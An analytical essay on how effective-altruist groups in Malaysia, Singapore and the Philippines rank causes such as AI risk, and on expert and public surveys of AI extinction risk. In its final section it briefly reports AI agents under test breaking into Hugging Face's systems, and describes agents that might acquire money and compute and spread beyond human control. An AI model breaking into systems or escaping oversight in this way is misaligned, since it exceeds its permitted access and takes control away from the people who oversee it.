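People who run effective-altruist groups in Malaysia or the Philippines accept the movement's method, which is to compare problems by scale, tractability and neglect and try to work on whichever ranks highest. Their choices can therefore show whether people outside the movement's centres reach the same priorities, including AI risk, when they apply it. Only about 7 per cent of respondents to the movement's survey come from low- and middle-income countries (LMICs), but several groups there have explained how they chose. They call prioritising causes for one country or region "local priorities research".

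### Malaysia's 43 causes

The Malaysian group gave the fullest account of its method. Five volunteers worked about two hours a week each from July 2020 to March 2021, roughly 300 hours in all. They wanted to know which causes mattered most in Malaysia, how to build the movement there and which local careers would do the most good. They went through five steps:

1. They brainstormed 43 causes and a list of factors for judging them.
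2. Each volunteer privately divided 100 points among the factors, and the group took the median for each. Neglectedness, cost-effectiveness and logistical difficulty received the most weight.
3. Each volunteer scored all 43 causes from one to five on those three factors, without doing any research. The group took the medians again, kept the best 12 causes and merged those that overlapped, which left eight.
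4. They chose 12 factors for the final round. Nine concerned impact, such as the strength of the evidence, timing and the risk of doing harm, and together counted for 60 per cent. The other three were the availability of funding, the availability of talent and the limits on how far the work could grow.
5. Each volunteer spent an hour reading about each of the eight causes and scored them privately. Where scores differed by more than two points, the group met to compare evidence, and members could then revise their scores.

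Scoring in private stops a confident member from swaying the others, and taking the median stops one extreme score from moving the result.

| Rank | Cause | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Building the effective-altruist community | 71.22% |
| 2 | Welfare of farmed land animals | 70.76% |
| 3 | Mental health | 70.56% |
| 4 | AI risks | 65.13% |
| 5 | Financial literacy | 64.62% |
| 6 | Family planning | 61.17% |
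| 7 | Welfare of farmed aquatic animals | 56.74% |
| 8 | Diversity and inclusion | 39.25% |

Less than a percentage point separates the first three causes, and about half a point separates AI risks from financial literacy. Only diversity and inclusion is far from the causes ranked next to it. Unsurprisingly, people who build the movement in their spare time put community building first. Its value depends on what the recruits go on to do, so it is not really a rival to the other causes.

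AI's fourth-place ranking is hard to interpret because the volunteers defined AI risks broadly, from the harms of existing systems to existential risk from a superintelligence. People could have given the cause a high score because they worried about biased software or because they worried about extinction.

The scoring method also limits how much a huge number of future lives can count. A factor with a tenth of the total weight adds at most ten percentage points, whether the cause affects a million people or a hundred trillion, whereas in an expected-value calculation a cause that affects a thousand times as many people can be worth a thousand times as much. AI also scores badly on strength of evidence, because nobody has hard data on what safety work achieves. The volunteers could therefore have agreed with every premise of the longtermist case and still ranked AI below mental health.

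They did not want anyone to take the ranking very seriously. They guessed that after another 40 hours of research there was an 80 per cent chance that at least four of the eight causes would stay on the list, and a 90 per cent chance that at least one would drop out. They were not trained researchers, although one had taken part in a programme run by Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start charities. They used a simplified version of its method. They did not publish the evidence behind each score, which they thought was probably in their messy meeting minutes, so other people would find the ranking difficult to check. They had never considered policies for economic growth, which they thought would probably have reached the top eight. They learned little from the project that would change their decisions.

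An organiser from the Philippines doubted that financial literacy and diversity belonged on the list, and asked why it included AI but not pandemics, better government decision-making or health in Malaysia's poorest areas. The Malaysians replied that their scores for financial literacy and diversity had varied widely. Most of them felt strongly about diversity because race and religion had divided the country for much of its modern history, but they would not be surprised if neither cause made the list in a second attempt.

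Another reader thought the volunteers had tried to redo the whole movement's research in a few months. This reader would have started from the movement's recommended causes and asked how each looked from Malaysia. One of the Malaysian organisers agreed, and no longer advised other groups to copy the method for a first attempt. The group had begun from scratch partly because many members wanted to consider causes that effective altruists do not usually recommend.

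### Singapore's case for AI safety

The same organiser had also taken part in Singapore's exercise, which did start from the movement's usual causes. Singapore is one of the world's richest countries, and its group concluded that its comparative advantages were AI safety and alternative proteins (meat substitutes made from plants or cultured cells).

The group's worksheet rates each cause by its importance to the whole world, and then by how neglected and tractable it is in Singapore. For AI, it takes a 5 per cent chance of extinction from an informal survey at a conference on catastrophic risks, multiplies it by Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁶ future people, and arrives at 500 trillion expected lives. That is the size of the whole problem, not what people in Singapore could achieve. But if they removed only a billionth of the risk, they would save an expected 500,000 lives. If the worksheet counted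 only the eight billion people now alive, the expected number of lives saved would be less than half of one.

On Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions, even $1 billion spent on AI safety would save fewer people alive today than the same sum spent on bednets. A small group in a small country can probably do less about the risk than a group near a leading AI laboratory, so its case for working on AI depends more on counting the lives of future people.

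The worksheet's case from local conditions is much stronger for alternative proteins than for AI. Temasek, a state-owned investment company in Singapore, had invested in several meat-substitute firms, and one local start-up was growing shrimp from cells. For AI, the group marked most of the questions about tractability "uncertain". It noted that Singapore's government seemed open to long-term thinking and had met Bostrom, and that the country is a neutral meeting place for rival powers. But it had no firm examples of Singapore influencing other countries' technology policies, and few of its members had the right technical training. The government has since used that neutrality to host talks on AI safety research, so the group's guess about its country was reasonable.

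AI came top in one of the Malaysian and Singaporean rankings and fourth in the other. A difference in moral outlook is unlikely to explain this, since the countries are neighbours and at least one person worked on both rankings. The groups used different methods, and their countries offer different opportunities. The Malaysian organiser thought that people who wanted to stay in Malaysia and work on AI would achieve the most by turning foreign research into policy advice for their own government.

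### What Filipino members prefer and what they do

In November 2020, EA Philippines asked its members which causes the global movement should prioritise. Of the 34 who replied, 71 per cent chose climate change. Global health tied for second place with improving rationality and decision-making, and mental health came fourth. When the group asked which causes members planned to give to, work on or volunteer for, global health came first.

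AI was not among the top four causes, but the community was young and new to effective altruism. The median age was 22, and 79 per cent had first heard of the movement in 2019 or 2020. In the movement's worldwide survey, more engaged members favour longtermist causes more strongly, so a similar group of newcomers in Manchester might have answered similarly. Climate change is also a natural concern in a country that typhoons hit regularly.

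The organisers also made their own list of eleven potential focus areas, ranging from poverty in the Philippines to building the movement there. Brian Tan, one of the group's founders, explained in *Cause Prioritization and High-Impact Careers Research* (2020) that 80,000 Hours aimed its advice at people in rich English-speaking countries, and that most Filipinos could not take the careers it listed. The group added in its annual report for 2020 that the recommended paths usually meant studying or working abroad. Tan had not updated the group's list since December 2020.

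Members' choice of work depended heavily on where they could find money and a job. Tan's *EA Philippines’ achievements during our Community Building Grant* reports 168 active members in January 2022, three-quarters of them university students. Three had started Animal Empathy Philippines, a group for animal advocates, with $64,000 from one of the movement's funds. Another ran a local project for a foreign fish-welfare charity. A team of five had $11,000 to look for promising mental-health charities in Southeast Asia. Tan also summarised four members' careers as examples of the group's influence. One member was studying cultured meat, one planned to work in health, and one had left the government's economic planning agency for Animal Empathy Philippines. The fourth had assisted the head of an organisation working on existential risk before joining a climate-education charity.

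AI had become more prominent at EA Philippines by 2023, when the group named longtermism as one of its four priority areas. The group reported to its funder that September that 297 Filipinos had finished an introductory course and 80 of them, about 27 per cent, had gone on to a more advanced one, up from 274 and 57 in the spring. Its target was 40 per cent. Two professionals were working on AI safety, and at least ten students were discussing it in depth. Ten of the thirteen participants in a reading group on AI safety stayed to the end, compared with eleven of eighteen in one on institutional decision-making.

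Two of the five members the report highlighted worked on AI. One had joined AI Safety Camp and was helping to write proposals for regulating high-risk AI with an expert who was drafting standards for the EU's AI Act. The other had attended a workshop on existential risk in Oxford and was studying AI forecasting under foreign mentors. The group warned that visas and the difficulty of studying abroad kept Filipinos from making the contacts they needed to work on longtermist causes. Some families also objected to unconventional careers. Given these obstacles, a total of two professionals is weak evidence about how many members think AI matters.

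Interest may have grown between 2020 and 2023 because ChatGPT appeared, because members had spent longer in the movement, or because the group depended on funders who cared about longtermism. The group listed that dependence as a weakness, and complained that the movement's international organisations understood little about how its ideas apply in poorer countries. Organisers reporting to a funder also have a reason to stress the priorities they share with it. The fund did not renew the grant.

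### Doing good with local resources, or for local people

Organisers have used the phrase "local priorities research" for two questions. One is how people in a country can do the most good for anyone in the world, given their money, skills and contacts. The other is how to do the most good for people in that country. A contributor to the EA Forum, who had discussed the problem with organisers in Latin America, suggested calling work on the first question "contextualisation research" and keeping "local priorities research" for the second.

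Preventing malaria is probably among the best things that someone in Burkina Faso can do both for the world and for the country. In richer countries, the best options for the world and for the country differ. According to a preliminary analysis that the contributor cites, health programmes would be about ten times more cost-effective in Nigeria than in Colombia, so a Colombian who counts everyone equally should usually give abroad or work remotely for an international organisation. Most large Latin American countries are in the same income group as Colombia or a higher one, so the contributor expected the same to be true across much of the region.

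Doebem, a Brazilian charity, looks for the best health and development charities in Brazil, so it never has to compare them with bednets in Africa or AI safety research in London. Its choices therefore don't show whether Brazilians who accept effective altruism's method would put AI first.

The choice of question makes a large difference to AI's ranking. Preventing human extinction would save everyone, but a purely local ranking would count only Malaysia's roughly 34 million people, less than half of one per cent of those an extinction would kill now. It would still count the full value of mental-health care in Malaysia. The Malaysian volunteers set out to find the top causes "in Malaysia" but did not settle which question they were asking, so AI's fourth place is even harder to interpret.

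Purely local research might still be the best use of a group's time if it raises enough money that donors would not have given abroad. A billionaire might want to spend only in Colombia, or a government might block donations abroad, as China's restrictions partly do. Since the estimated gap is tenfold, local charities would need to raise ten times as much as foreign ones to do the same good. Evidence from the United States suggests a much smaller difference in what donors give. GiveDirectly, a cash-transfer charity, raised $114.3 million for poor American families and $53.7 million for a Covid-19 programme in Africa, about twice as much for the domestic cause. If Colombian donors had the same preference, an appeal for Colombian charities would do about a fifth as much good as an appeal for Nigerian ones.

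That comparison leaves out later donations. GiveDirectly claims that publicity from its American programme led to much larger donations to people in extreme poverty abroad. This claim made the contributor more hopeful about local research, but they wanted someone to check whether the programme had caused the increase.

### Drift or correction

Some effective altruists worry that a group which studies local problems will lose its impartiality. They fear that its charity list will attract people who care mainly about their own country, that these people will recruit others like themselves, and that the group may end up far more local than its founders intended. Volunteers may also use poor research to justify causes they already liked. When EA Philippines prepared a list of effective charities working in the country, the organisers asked readers whether publishing it would make people think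 effective altruism was only about health and donations, and not about longtermist causes and careers.

Others think the movement's supposedly global list of causes is already local, because people in rich countries wrote most of it and may have left out problems they have never faced. In *Is region-level cause prioritization research valuable to spot promising long-term priority causes*, a participant who hoped for similar research in South America noted that groups in poorer countries had come up with some surprisingly different causes. The participant wondered whether the movement could stay neutral between causes by combining many regional lists into a worldwide portfolio.

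A reply in the same discussion gave the best argument that regional research will find little. It argued that a country usually suits a cause because of traits it shares with other countries. Many countries have high meat consumption, corrupt institutions or malaria, and only a few could build advanced AI. About five countries, often on different continents, suit any given cause, so a promising problem that exists in only one place should be rare.

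The argument is sound but incomplete, because outsiders can also miss problems that several countries share. A problem found in five poor countries could stay off the list for years if few of the movement's researchers live in any of them. Other participants suggested the civil war in Cameroon, the control of epidemics where they begin, and campaigns for animals, which people often resent when foreigners lead them. These examples show that local people are better at some kinds of work, but not that the movement's researchers had overlooked the causes.

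Another participant mentioned criminal justice reform in the United States, which Open Philanthropy funded because the country imprisons so many people. This is the clearest example in the discussion of the bias that organisers in poorer countries complain about, because the movement's money went to a problem specific to one rich country. But the foundation is American and may have chosen the problem because it understood its own country best.

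Malaysia's list is one of the few tests of whether people who start from scratch find new causes. Six of its eight causes are familiar to effective altruists anywhere. The volunteers who compiled it thought the other two, financial literacy and diversity, were the most likely to drop off. This is weak evidence against the idea that the global list has large gaps. But the volunteers had all read the movement's material before brainstorming, and they discarded most of their 43 ideas without researching them.

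Sam Ackary, who co-directed the Philippine group for two years, has proposed a more direct test. In *Mapping the most neglected high impact opportunities in the Philippines*, an appeal on the crowdfunding site Manifund, she asks for $940 to interview eight to twelve people over six to eight weeks. Filipino members have founded organisations in AI safety, biosecurity, animal welfare, alternative proteins and mental health. Ackary notes that earlier research started from lists like that of 80,000 Hours, and suspects that it missed causes that already attract Filipinos, such as politics, education and fighting corruption. She is looking for causes that meet strict standards of effectiveness and that local people are able to pursue.

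She plans to interview people outside the movement as well as members, and acknowledges that too many like-minded interviewees would leave her hypothesis untested. Even good interviews could show only that Filipinos care about corruption and have ideas for reducing it. To show that the global list is wrong, she would also need to estimate what an anti-corruption campaign achieves per dollar and compare that with bednets or AI safety. Her budget pays for one sample profile of a cause, so any comparison would have to come later.

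The critics who call effective altruism neocolonial object that outsiders choose priorities for poorer countries. Local research gives people who live there some power over that choice, but their power is limited as long as the same foreign funders decide which groups survive.

### Career advice for members in poorer countries

In a career guide for people in low- and middle-income countries, members from India, Malaysia and Colombia advise newcomers to build skills first, learn the movement's ideas and criticise them, and then work on global problems unless they have a clear reason to work on local ones. They argue that the world's most important problem is unlikely to exist only in one's own country, especially if that country is not among the poorest. They also think people from low- and middle-income countries could improve decisions in the movement's leading organisations, which white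 men from rich countries dominate.

The guide allows several exceptions. Someone with unusual contacts or experience at home may achieve more there. In India, China or Brazil, a national policy can affect hundreds of millions of people, so a career in the civil service might be one of the best available. Other people can't move or don't want to leave their families, and the guide says the movement should respect that.

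Standard career advice also assumes choices that many people don't have. In India, marks in an entrance or school-leaving exam largely determine what a student can study, so advice to switch to computer science or economics may come too late. In many countries, weak English is a greater obstacle than lack of ability. The writers recommend improving it early because the movement makes most of its important decisions in English.

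They suggest that a group should attempt local research only if it has at least 100 hours to spend over more than six months, members who have studied and criticised the movement's ideas, and some record of finishing similar projects. The Malaysian volunteers had about three times that many hours and still learned little that affected their decisions, so time alone is not enough. For charities, the writers recommend checking whether any organisations already trusted by international evaluators operate in the country. The Philippine group did this for Vitamin Angels, which gives children vitamin A, and estimated that its programme there was 3.8 times as cost-effective as GiveDirectly's cash transfers.

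People who follow the default advice will find more work in rich countries. One member counted 15 jobs in low- and middle-income countries among the most recommended vacancies on 80,000 Hours' board, against 336 in high-income countries. An undated count on the movement's opportunities board shows 168 openings in the United States, 49 in Britain, 42 in Asia, 33 in Africa and 14 in South America. It also shows 181 remote openings, which people could in principle take without emigrating, but EA Philippines reported that employers discriminated against Filipinos even for remote work.

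This kind of advice may shrink a local group, since its most ambitious members will leave. One reader of the guide thought the loss could be temporary. The reader had noticed that several of the movement's thriving communities outside its traditional centres had a few people who first worked abroad and then advised others at home.

The guide also tells organisers not to copy the global list, and to encourage members to make their own best guesses about global priorities and existential risks. Members who do this may conclude that AI deserves more or less attention than the movement gives it. The career advice assumes that most people will end up working on the movement's current priorities anyway, and describes those priorities as best guesses that may have large blind spots.

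## Whether concern about AI varies by region, and whether wording matters

Researchers can also ask people how dangerous they think AI is without mentioning utilitarianism, future generations or effective altruism. AI specialists have answered such questions since 2016, and pollsters asked the public in many countries in 2026. People well beyond Britain and America fear losing control of AI. However, few of the surveys compare regions, and a small change in wording can affect the answers as much as asking on a different continent.

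### AI researchers in Asia, Europe and North America

The longest series of expert surveys comes from AI Impacts, a Californian research group concerned with existential risk, which questions people who publish at leading AI conferences. In the 2016 round, Asian respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people within 30 years, while North Americans expected this to take 74. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda on preventing extinction, quotes both figures. This regional difference was about timing rather than danger. The median respondent in the whole sample gave a 5 per cent chance that the long-run result would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". When a different team asked 296 conference presenters in 2019, the median was 2 per cent, according to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022).

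In 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers, about 15 per cent of those it had contacted. It asked some of them how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per cent, because a minority gave very high figures. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports the survey, gives a median estimate of extinction-level risk of 10 per cent among researchers with Asian degrees and 5 per cent among those with European or North American ones.

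If researchers had mostly learned to worry about AI from effective altruists, we would expect the opposite, since most of the movement's members live in Europe and North America. But the gap may be smaller than it looks. People asked for a probability tend to choose round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion can move the median from 5 to 10 per cent. Between the 2023 round and the next one, the median for the whole sample doubled in this way, while the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent. Where someone studied is also an imperfect guide to where they formed their views, since an engineer with a degree from Beijing may have spent ten years in California.

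AI Impacts carried out the next round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, reports that the group sent 19,874 invitations and analysed 1,580 replies. About half of the respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or comparable disempowerment, and 26 per cent gave at least a 25 per cent chance. Thirty-four per cent would feel most optimistic if AI advanced more slowly over the next five years, and the same share if it advanced faster. Portfolio gives results only for the whole sample, so they do not show whether the difference between Asia and the West persisted.

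Leaders of the existential-risk community are more pessimistic than the researchers. In February 2026, the median estimate among 59 of them was a 25 per cent chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

A survey that let researchers name their own fears got very different results. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed replies that 4,260 people gave in the summer of 2024. They were only about 4 per cent of the 99,516 people invited, all of whom had written AI papers. Asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", 3 per cent named existential risk and 4 per cent named keeping AI aligned or under control. The most common worry was malicious use, at 11 per cent. One respondent said the problem was people deploying much stupider AI for their own benefit, not rogue superintelligence.

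The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues is compatible with the AI Impacts survey, since a researcher may give extinction a 10 per cent chance and still worry most about the disinformation she sees every day. O'Donovan and colleagues think their result corrects the emphasis on extinction in public debate, and they criticise AI Impacts for treating researchers as forecasters.

Respondents to the open question worked in 92 countries, but the analysis compares them by gender, type of employer and opinion, not by region. The one geographical check, on researchers in Britain, found no substantial differences on any major issue. Of the 714 respondents in low- and middle-income countries, 60 per cent worked in China or India, which leaves fewer than 300 for all of Africa, Latin America and the rest of Asia. The questionnaire was in English and went to people who publish in English, so it excluded,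 for example, Brazilians who publish only in Portuguese.

Surveys that advertise an international panel have a different weakness, which is how they recruit participants. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts answer in rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's. Of its 272 participants, 163 came from direct invitations and colleagues' nominations, and the rest from a public form and professional networks. Most ways of qualifying required experience in AI laboratories or in AI governance, safety or risk, so people already worried about AI were probably more likely to take part. *Will AI End Humanity?*, by the Indian broadcaster NDTV, reports the panel's estimate of a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe within five years unless safeguards improve. The panel defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or over $100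 billion in losses, and a single very bad cyberattack could cost that much without threatening humanity's survival.

### How the question changes researchers' answers

AI Impacts gave each respondent in 2023 one of three versions of its question about extinction.

| What researchers estimated the chance of | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
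| Human inability to control advanced AI causing it | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances causing it within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the second probability cannot be higher than the first. Yet the change in wording raised the median estimate from 5 to 10 per cent, a difference as large as the one between researchers with Western degrees and those with Asian degrees. Different people answered each version, so no individual gave contradictory answers, but mentioning control may have made a vague danger easier to imagine.

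Laypeople's answers can vary far more. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* describes an experiment in which Ezra Karger and colleagues asked college graduates to estimate the existential risk from AI. Their estimates differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on the method, and were much lower when the graduates first saw the odds of other rare events. So an estimate of one in ten from such a survey is good evidence that the respondent takes the danger seriously, but poor evidence of how large they think it is.

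Another change of wording made little difference. AI Impacts asked 1,329 researchers how much society should prioritise AI safety research, and for some of them added the reduction of bias to its list of examples. Support was about the same in both groups, although policy researchers such as those at AlgorithmWatch tend to treat long-term safety and fairness as competing for attention. Overall, 70 per cent wanted safety research to be a higher priority.

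Some specialists object to the survey itself. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined to take part because he thought many questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Critics have also linked the survey to effective altruism. Its questions never mention the movement, but researchers who recognise the organisers may answer or refuse on that basis. If others refuse for the same reason, the published estimates are too high. But *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many highly skilled machine-learning specialists had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety, so some low estimates may come from people who have never examined the argument.

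### Public opinion in rich and poor countries

The most direct recent question to the public came from a poll by Public First for the news organisation Politico. Public First surveyed more than 2,000 adults in each of Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the United States between 13 and 15 September 2026. According to Irtafax's Ukrainian-language report *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*, between 55 and 65 per cent of respondents, depending on the country, saw at least a "moderate" risk of AI destroying humanity, while between 22 and 33 per cent thought the risk was very low or nonexistent.

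American answers were the most detailed. In The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17 per cent of Americans thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. Trump and Harris voters were equally likely to choose the most extreme answer. The average for that answer across the six countries was 12 per cent, so the average for the other five must have been about 11 per cent. "Moderate" is hard to interpret because respondents did not give probabilities, and one person may use the word for a 2 per cent chance of extinction and another for a 30 per cent chance.

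Public First also asked people to choose between pausing AI, because it is already good enough, and developing it further for its benefits. According to *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, an article by the Romanian news channel Digi24, support for a pause ranged from 45 per cent in Germany to 51 per cent in Britain. With samples of this size, the six-point gap is probably real, but it is small. The wording may also have put off people who want a pause out of fear but would still like better AI.

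In Russia, the science site Naked Science and the pollster Russian Field asked 1,800 adults in November 2026 whether fears of AI escaping human control were justified or exaggerated. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* reports that 18 per cent called them definitely justified and 41 per cent somewhat justified, a total of 59 per cent, although its text gives the total as more than 60. The share rose with age, from 49 per cent of people under 30 to 68 per cent of those over 60. The total is similar to the Western figures, but this does not show that Russians and Canadians are equally afraid, because someone can think AI will escape control without thinking it will kill everyone.

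The polls that cover poorer countries mostly ask about other things. In *AI becomes a top global concern*, Zhang and Johnson describe a separate Public First survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Brazil, India, Indonesia, Nigeria and South Africa. Just over a third ranked AI among their main concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. Loss of human control was one of the most common fears, and many respondents described scenarios in which AI "takes control".

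People in rich countries, above all the United States and Canada, were generally the most pessimistic about whether AI would make society better or worse. Nigerians were the most optimistic, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil. Zhang and Johnson connect this with hopes for economic growth in poorer countries and fears for office jobs in richer ones. The Pew Research Center's 37-country survey also concentrates on the economy. In its report, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026), Jordan Lippert describes both concern and excitement about AI, with pessimism about jobs and inequality.

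People can be optimistic about AI and still fear catastrophe. Among the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023, nearly half of those who expected more good than harm from advanced AI gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. A Nigerian may likewise expect AI to make her country richer and worry that people could lose control of it. But if she expects a great deal from AI, she will see more to lose from a pause than a Canadian who expects little. Regions could therefore disagree about slowing AI even if they shared the same moral philosophy and the same estimates of the danger.

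### Tests of the movement's vocabulary

Rethink Priorities, the think tank that runs the surveys of effective altruists, has tested whether the movement's terms put people off. In one study, it showed about 2,100 American adults the names of several ideas, short descriptions without the names, or both. Respondents rated each idea on a seven-point scale from strong dislike to strong liking. Most ideas scored better with a description than with only a name, largely because many people stayed neutral about terms they did not understand.

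"Longtermism" was the exception. People rated it poorly in all three forms, and describing it in MacAskill's milder sense did little to help. That description leaves out strong longtermism, so bad press about the stronger theory is not needed to explain the low score. Respondents also chose "longtermism" least often as their favourite and most often as their least favourite. "Existential risk reduction" did better, and "global catastrophic risk reduction" came close to the most popular names.

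A study of about 1,200 British adults compared the general ideas with particular causes. The table's last column gives the probability that someone would rate AI safety above each item, where 50 per cent would mean no preference.

| Idea or cause, with its description | Average rating out of 7 | Probability of preferring AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 6.00 | — |
| Global catastrophic risk reduction | 5.95 | 51% |
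| Effective giving | 5.65 | 61% |
| Longtermism | 4.75 | 78% |

Effective altruism scored about the same as effective giving and action on climate change. Longtermism again scored lowest, but its 4.75 was above the middle of the scale, so British respondents liked it less rather than rejecting it. It was also the topic they least wanted to learn more about. Younger people liked it somewhat better than older people.

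Rethink Priorities ran prediction markets on six of the comparisons, and traders got four wrong. For example, they expected the British to prefer effective altruism to reducing global catastrophic risk. People who discuss outreach evidently have poor intuitions about what outsiders like.

A third study asked about 1,400 Americans how they felt about movements supporting various causes, described in either moderate or more provocative terms. For AI, the moderate description mentioned safety through research and regulation, and the provocative one mentioned threats that could cause human extinction. Provocative wording generally lowered approval, by a lot when the cause was the interests of machines that might be conscious and hardly at all when it was pandemics. The provocative text on pandemics also mentioned the destruction of humanity, so the idea of extinction does not by itself repel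 people. They may accept it more readily when they have recently lived through a milder version of the danger.

The analysts regard all three as pilot studies. Respondents rated several items side by side, which could exaggerate differences that someone who saw only one idea would not notice. Approval is also a weak measure of success, since most of the New York students who liked an introduction to effective altruism did nothing further.

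The participants were members of the public in Britain and the United States, which is the most important limit on what the tests can show about reception abroad. The tests included no separate sample of AI researchers. The closest thing to a test elsewhere is the German translator's poll of 32 people, which compared possible names for longtermism. AI Impacts has tried different wordings in its surveys of AI specialists, but they concerned the danger and not the movement. Nobody seems to have checked whether a computer scientist in Seoul or Nairobi reads an argument about AI more favourably when it leaves out longtermism.

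### Zabel's case for leaving the philosophy out

In *EA and Longtermism*, Claire Zabel (2023) argued that recruiters should often leave out both ideas. She led the Open Philanthropy team that funded longtermist community-building, but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. Like many of her colleagues, she had come to existential risk through effective altruism. By 2022, when she drafted the essay, she no longer thought people needed EA or longtermism to reach the same priorities.

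Her argument begins with the empirical claim that AI could plausibly kill everyone soon. If so, you and the people you love might die because a small group is being reckless with technology. Ordinary morality already condemns that, as many popular stories about saving the world suggest, so someone who accepts the claim has enough reason to act. Longtermism instead asks people to care, for abstract reasons, about strangers who may live thousands of years from now, and it suggests that the danger is remote.

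Zabel thought the old approach had made more sense when AI seemed far off, because a small or distant danger matters much more to someone who gives moral weight to future people. AI had since advanced quickly, more credible people had explained the alignment problem, and Covid-19 had shown that respected institutions could mishandle a disaster. She suspected her colleagues overvalued the philosophical route because it had worked on them. She also found it "a bit dicey" to introduce newcomers to effective altruism while expecting them to end up working on existential risk, a worry similar to Gleiberman's.

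She wanted to keep the EA route but move a moderate share of recruitment away from it for a few years. She acknowledged, as evidence against her view, that she knew of relatively few people who worked full-time on AI or biological risks and had come through arguments about existential risk alone. That may be due as much to earlier recruiting as to the arguments, because recruiters had mostly used EA for a decade.

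Several readers feared that people recruited in this way would be less committed or less adaptable. Nick Laing compared effective altruism to religions and the civil rights movement, and argued that lasting movements need deep philosophical foundations. Jelle Donders pointed out that an effective altruist will move to another cause if the evidence changes, while someone recruited only to fight existential risk might become dogmatic about it. These worries are reasonable when applied to a movement's leaders, but they matter less for an engineer who tests models or an official who drafts a safety law, because neither needs to rank all the world's problems.

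Another reader, JBentham, argued that it can also be dishonest to persuade people with reasons that you do not find the most compelling yourself. A longtermist can avoid this by saying that she has further reasons, and in most cases she really does fear for her family too.

The most damaging objection came from a reader called Arepo, who thought the new message had the same mismatch as the old one. The warning "you and everyone you love might die" applies to any enormous disaster, but longtermists care far more about extinction than about a nuclear war or pandemic that kills 90 per cent of humanity. A recruit who joined to protect her children might be surprised to find her colleagues neglecting nuclear war. Arepo thought "existential risk" was the wrong label for a movement that meant to protect people from such disasters. Rethink Priorities later found that people liked "global catastrophic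 risk reduction" about as much as AI safety, which is a practical reason to agree.

Jaime Sevilla, the Spanish director of the research group Epoch AI, went further than Zabel and would have dropped "existential risk" too, because Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit argument supports most of the same policies. A researcher called Vanessa, who described preventing AI catastrophe as her life's mission, was the kind of person Zabel hoped to recruit. She rejected utilitarianism, valued herself and the people around her far more than strangers, and considered a disaster that killed 99.99 per cent of people about as bad as extinction.

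Vanessa's view would be familiar to Mengzi or to Metz's defenders of family duty, so Zabel's message might be better received than longtermism in places where many people hold such values. Andrew Yao's reception in China is a hint that it could be. Zabel's essay does not test this, and the comments come from people already interested enough to read the EA Forum.

### Whether the events of 2026 loosened the tie

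In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Other developers then disclosed similar incidents. Early in September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and within days Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. A Bloomberg article published in Greek by Insider.gr suggests that these two months may have brought the fears of so-called doomers into public consciousness.

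Journalists far from Oxford and California can now explain the danger of AI without explaining effective altruism or longtermism. NDTV bases its case on Coxon, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the attack on Hugging Face and attempts to use AI to develop biological weapons. Hinton thinks a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade is not unreasonable, though he says nobody knows how to estimate it. Portfolio introduces Hungarian readers to extinction risk through AI Impacts' survey and warnings from laboratory staff, and does not mention effective altruism. These articles also have a shorter time frame than the longtermist argument, because a disaster expected within ten years would kill many of today's readers.

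Insiders have also stopped relying on the argument in public. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support international tools for slowing AI development. It warns that companies may soon automate AI research and that the resulting systems could exceed people's ability to understand or control them, but it does not appeal to the number of future people. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, describes agents that might earn money, buy computing power and spread across networks beyond human control.

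Politicians now argue mostly about competition and trust. Axios reports that the American Treasury responded to calls for a pause by saying that China would not pause. Ursula von der Leyen told the European Parliament in September that if the people who develop the technology are clear about the danger, Europeans should be too. Digi24 presents her as joining the calls for a pause, while Irtafax describes her position more cautiously as support for careful development. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, told Canada's House of Commons in March that dangerous models able to evade human control were "on the horizon", according to International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Politicians can act on such warnings from developers and scientists without taking an interest in longtermist philosophy.

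The tie remains, however. The same Australian article lists Yudkowsky among its five experts, and the Greek one introduces the doomers through the book he published with Nate Soares in 2025. Journalists still take much of their evidence from organisations that study existential risk. Portfolio relies on AI Impacts, and NDTV also quotes a poll by the Existential Risk Observatory. Anthropic has roots in the movement too, since Bankman-Fried's FTX was among its largest early investors. Critics such as Gleiberman will notice these connections, though readers of the Greek article may not.

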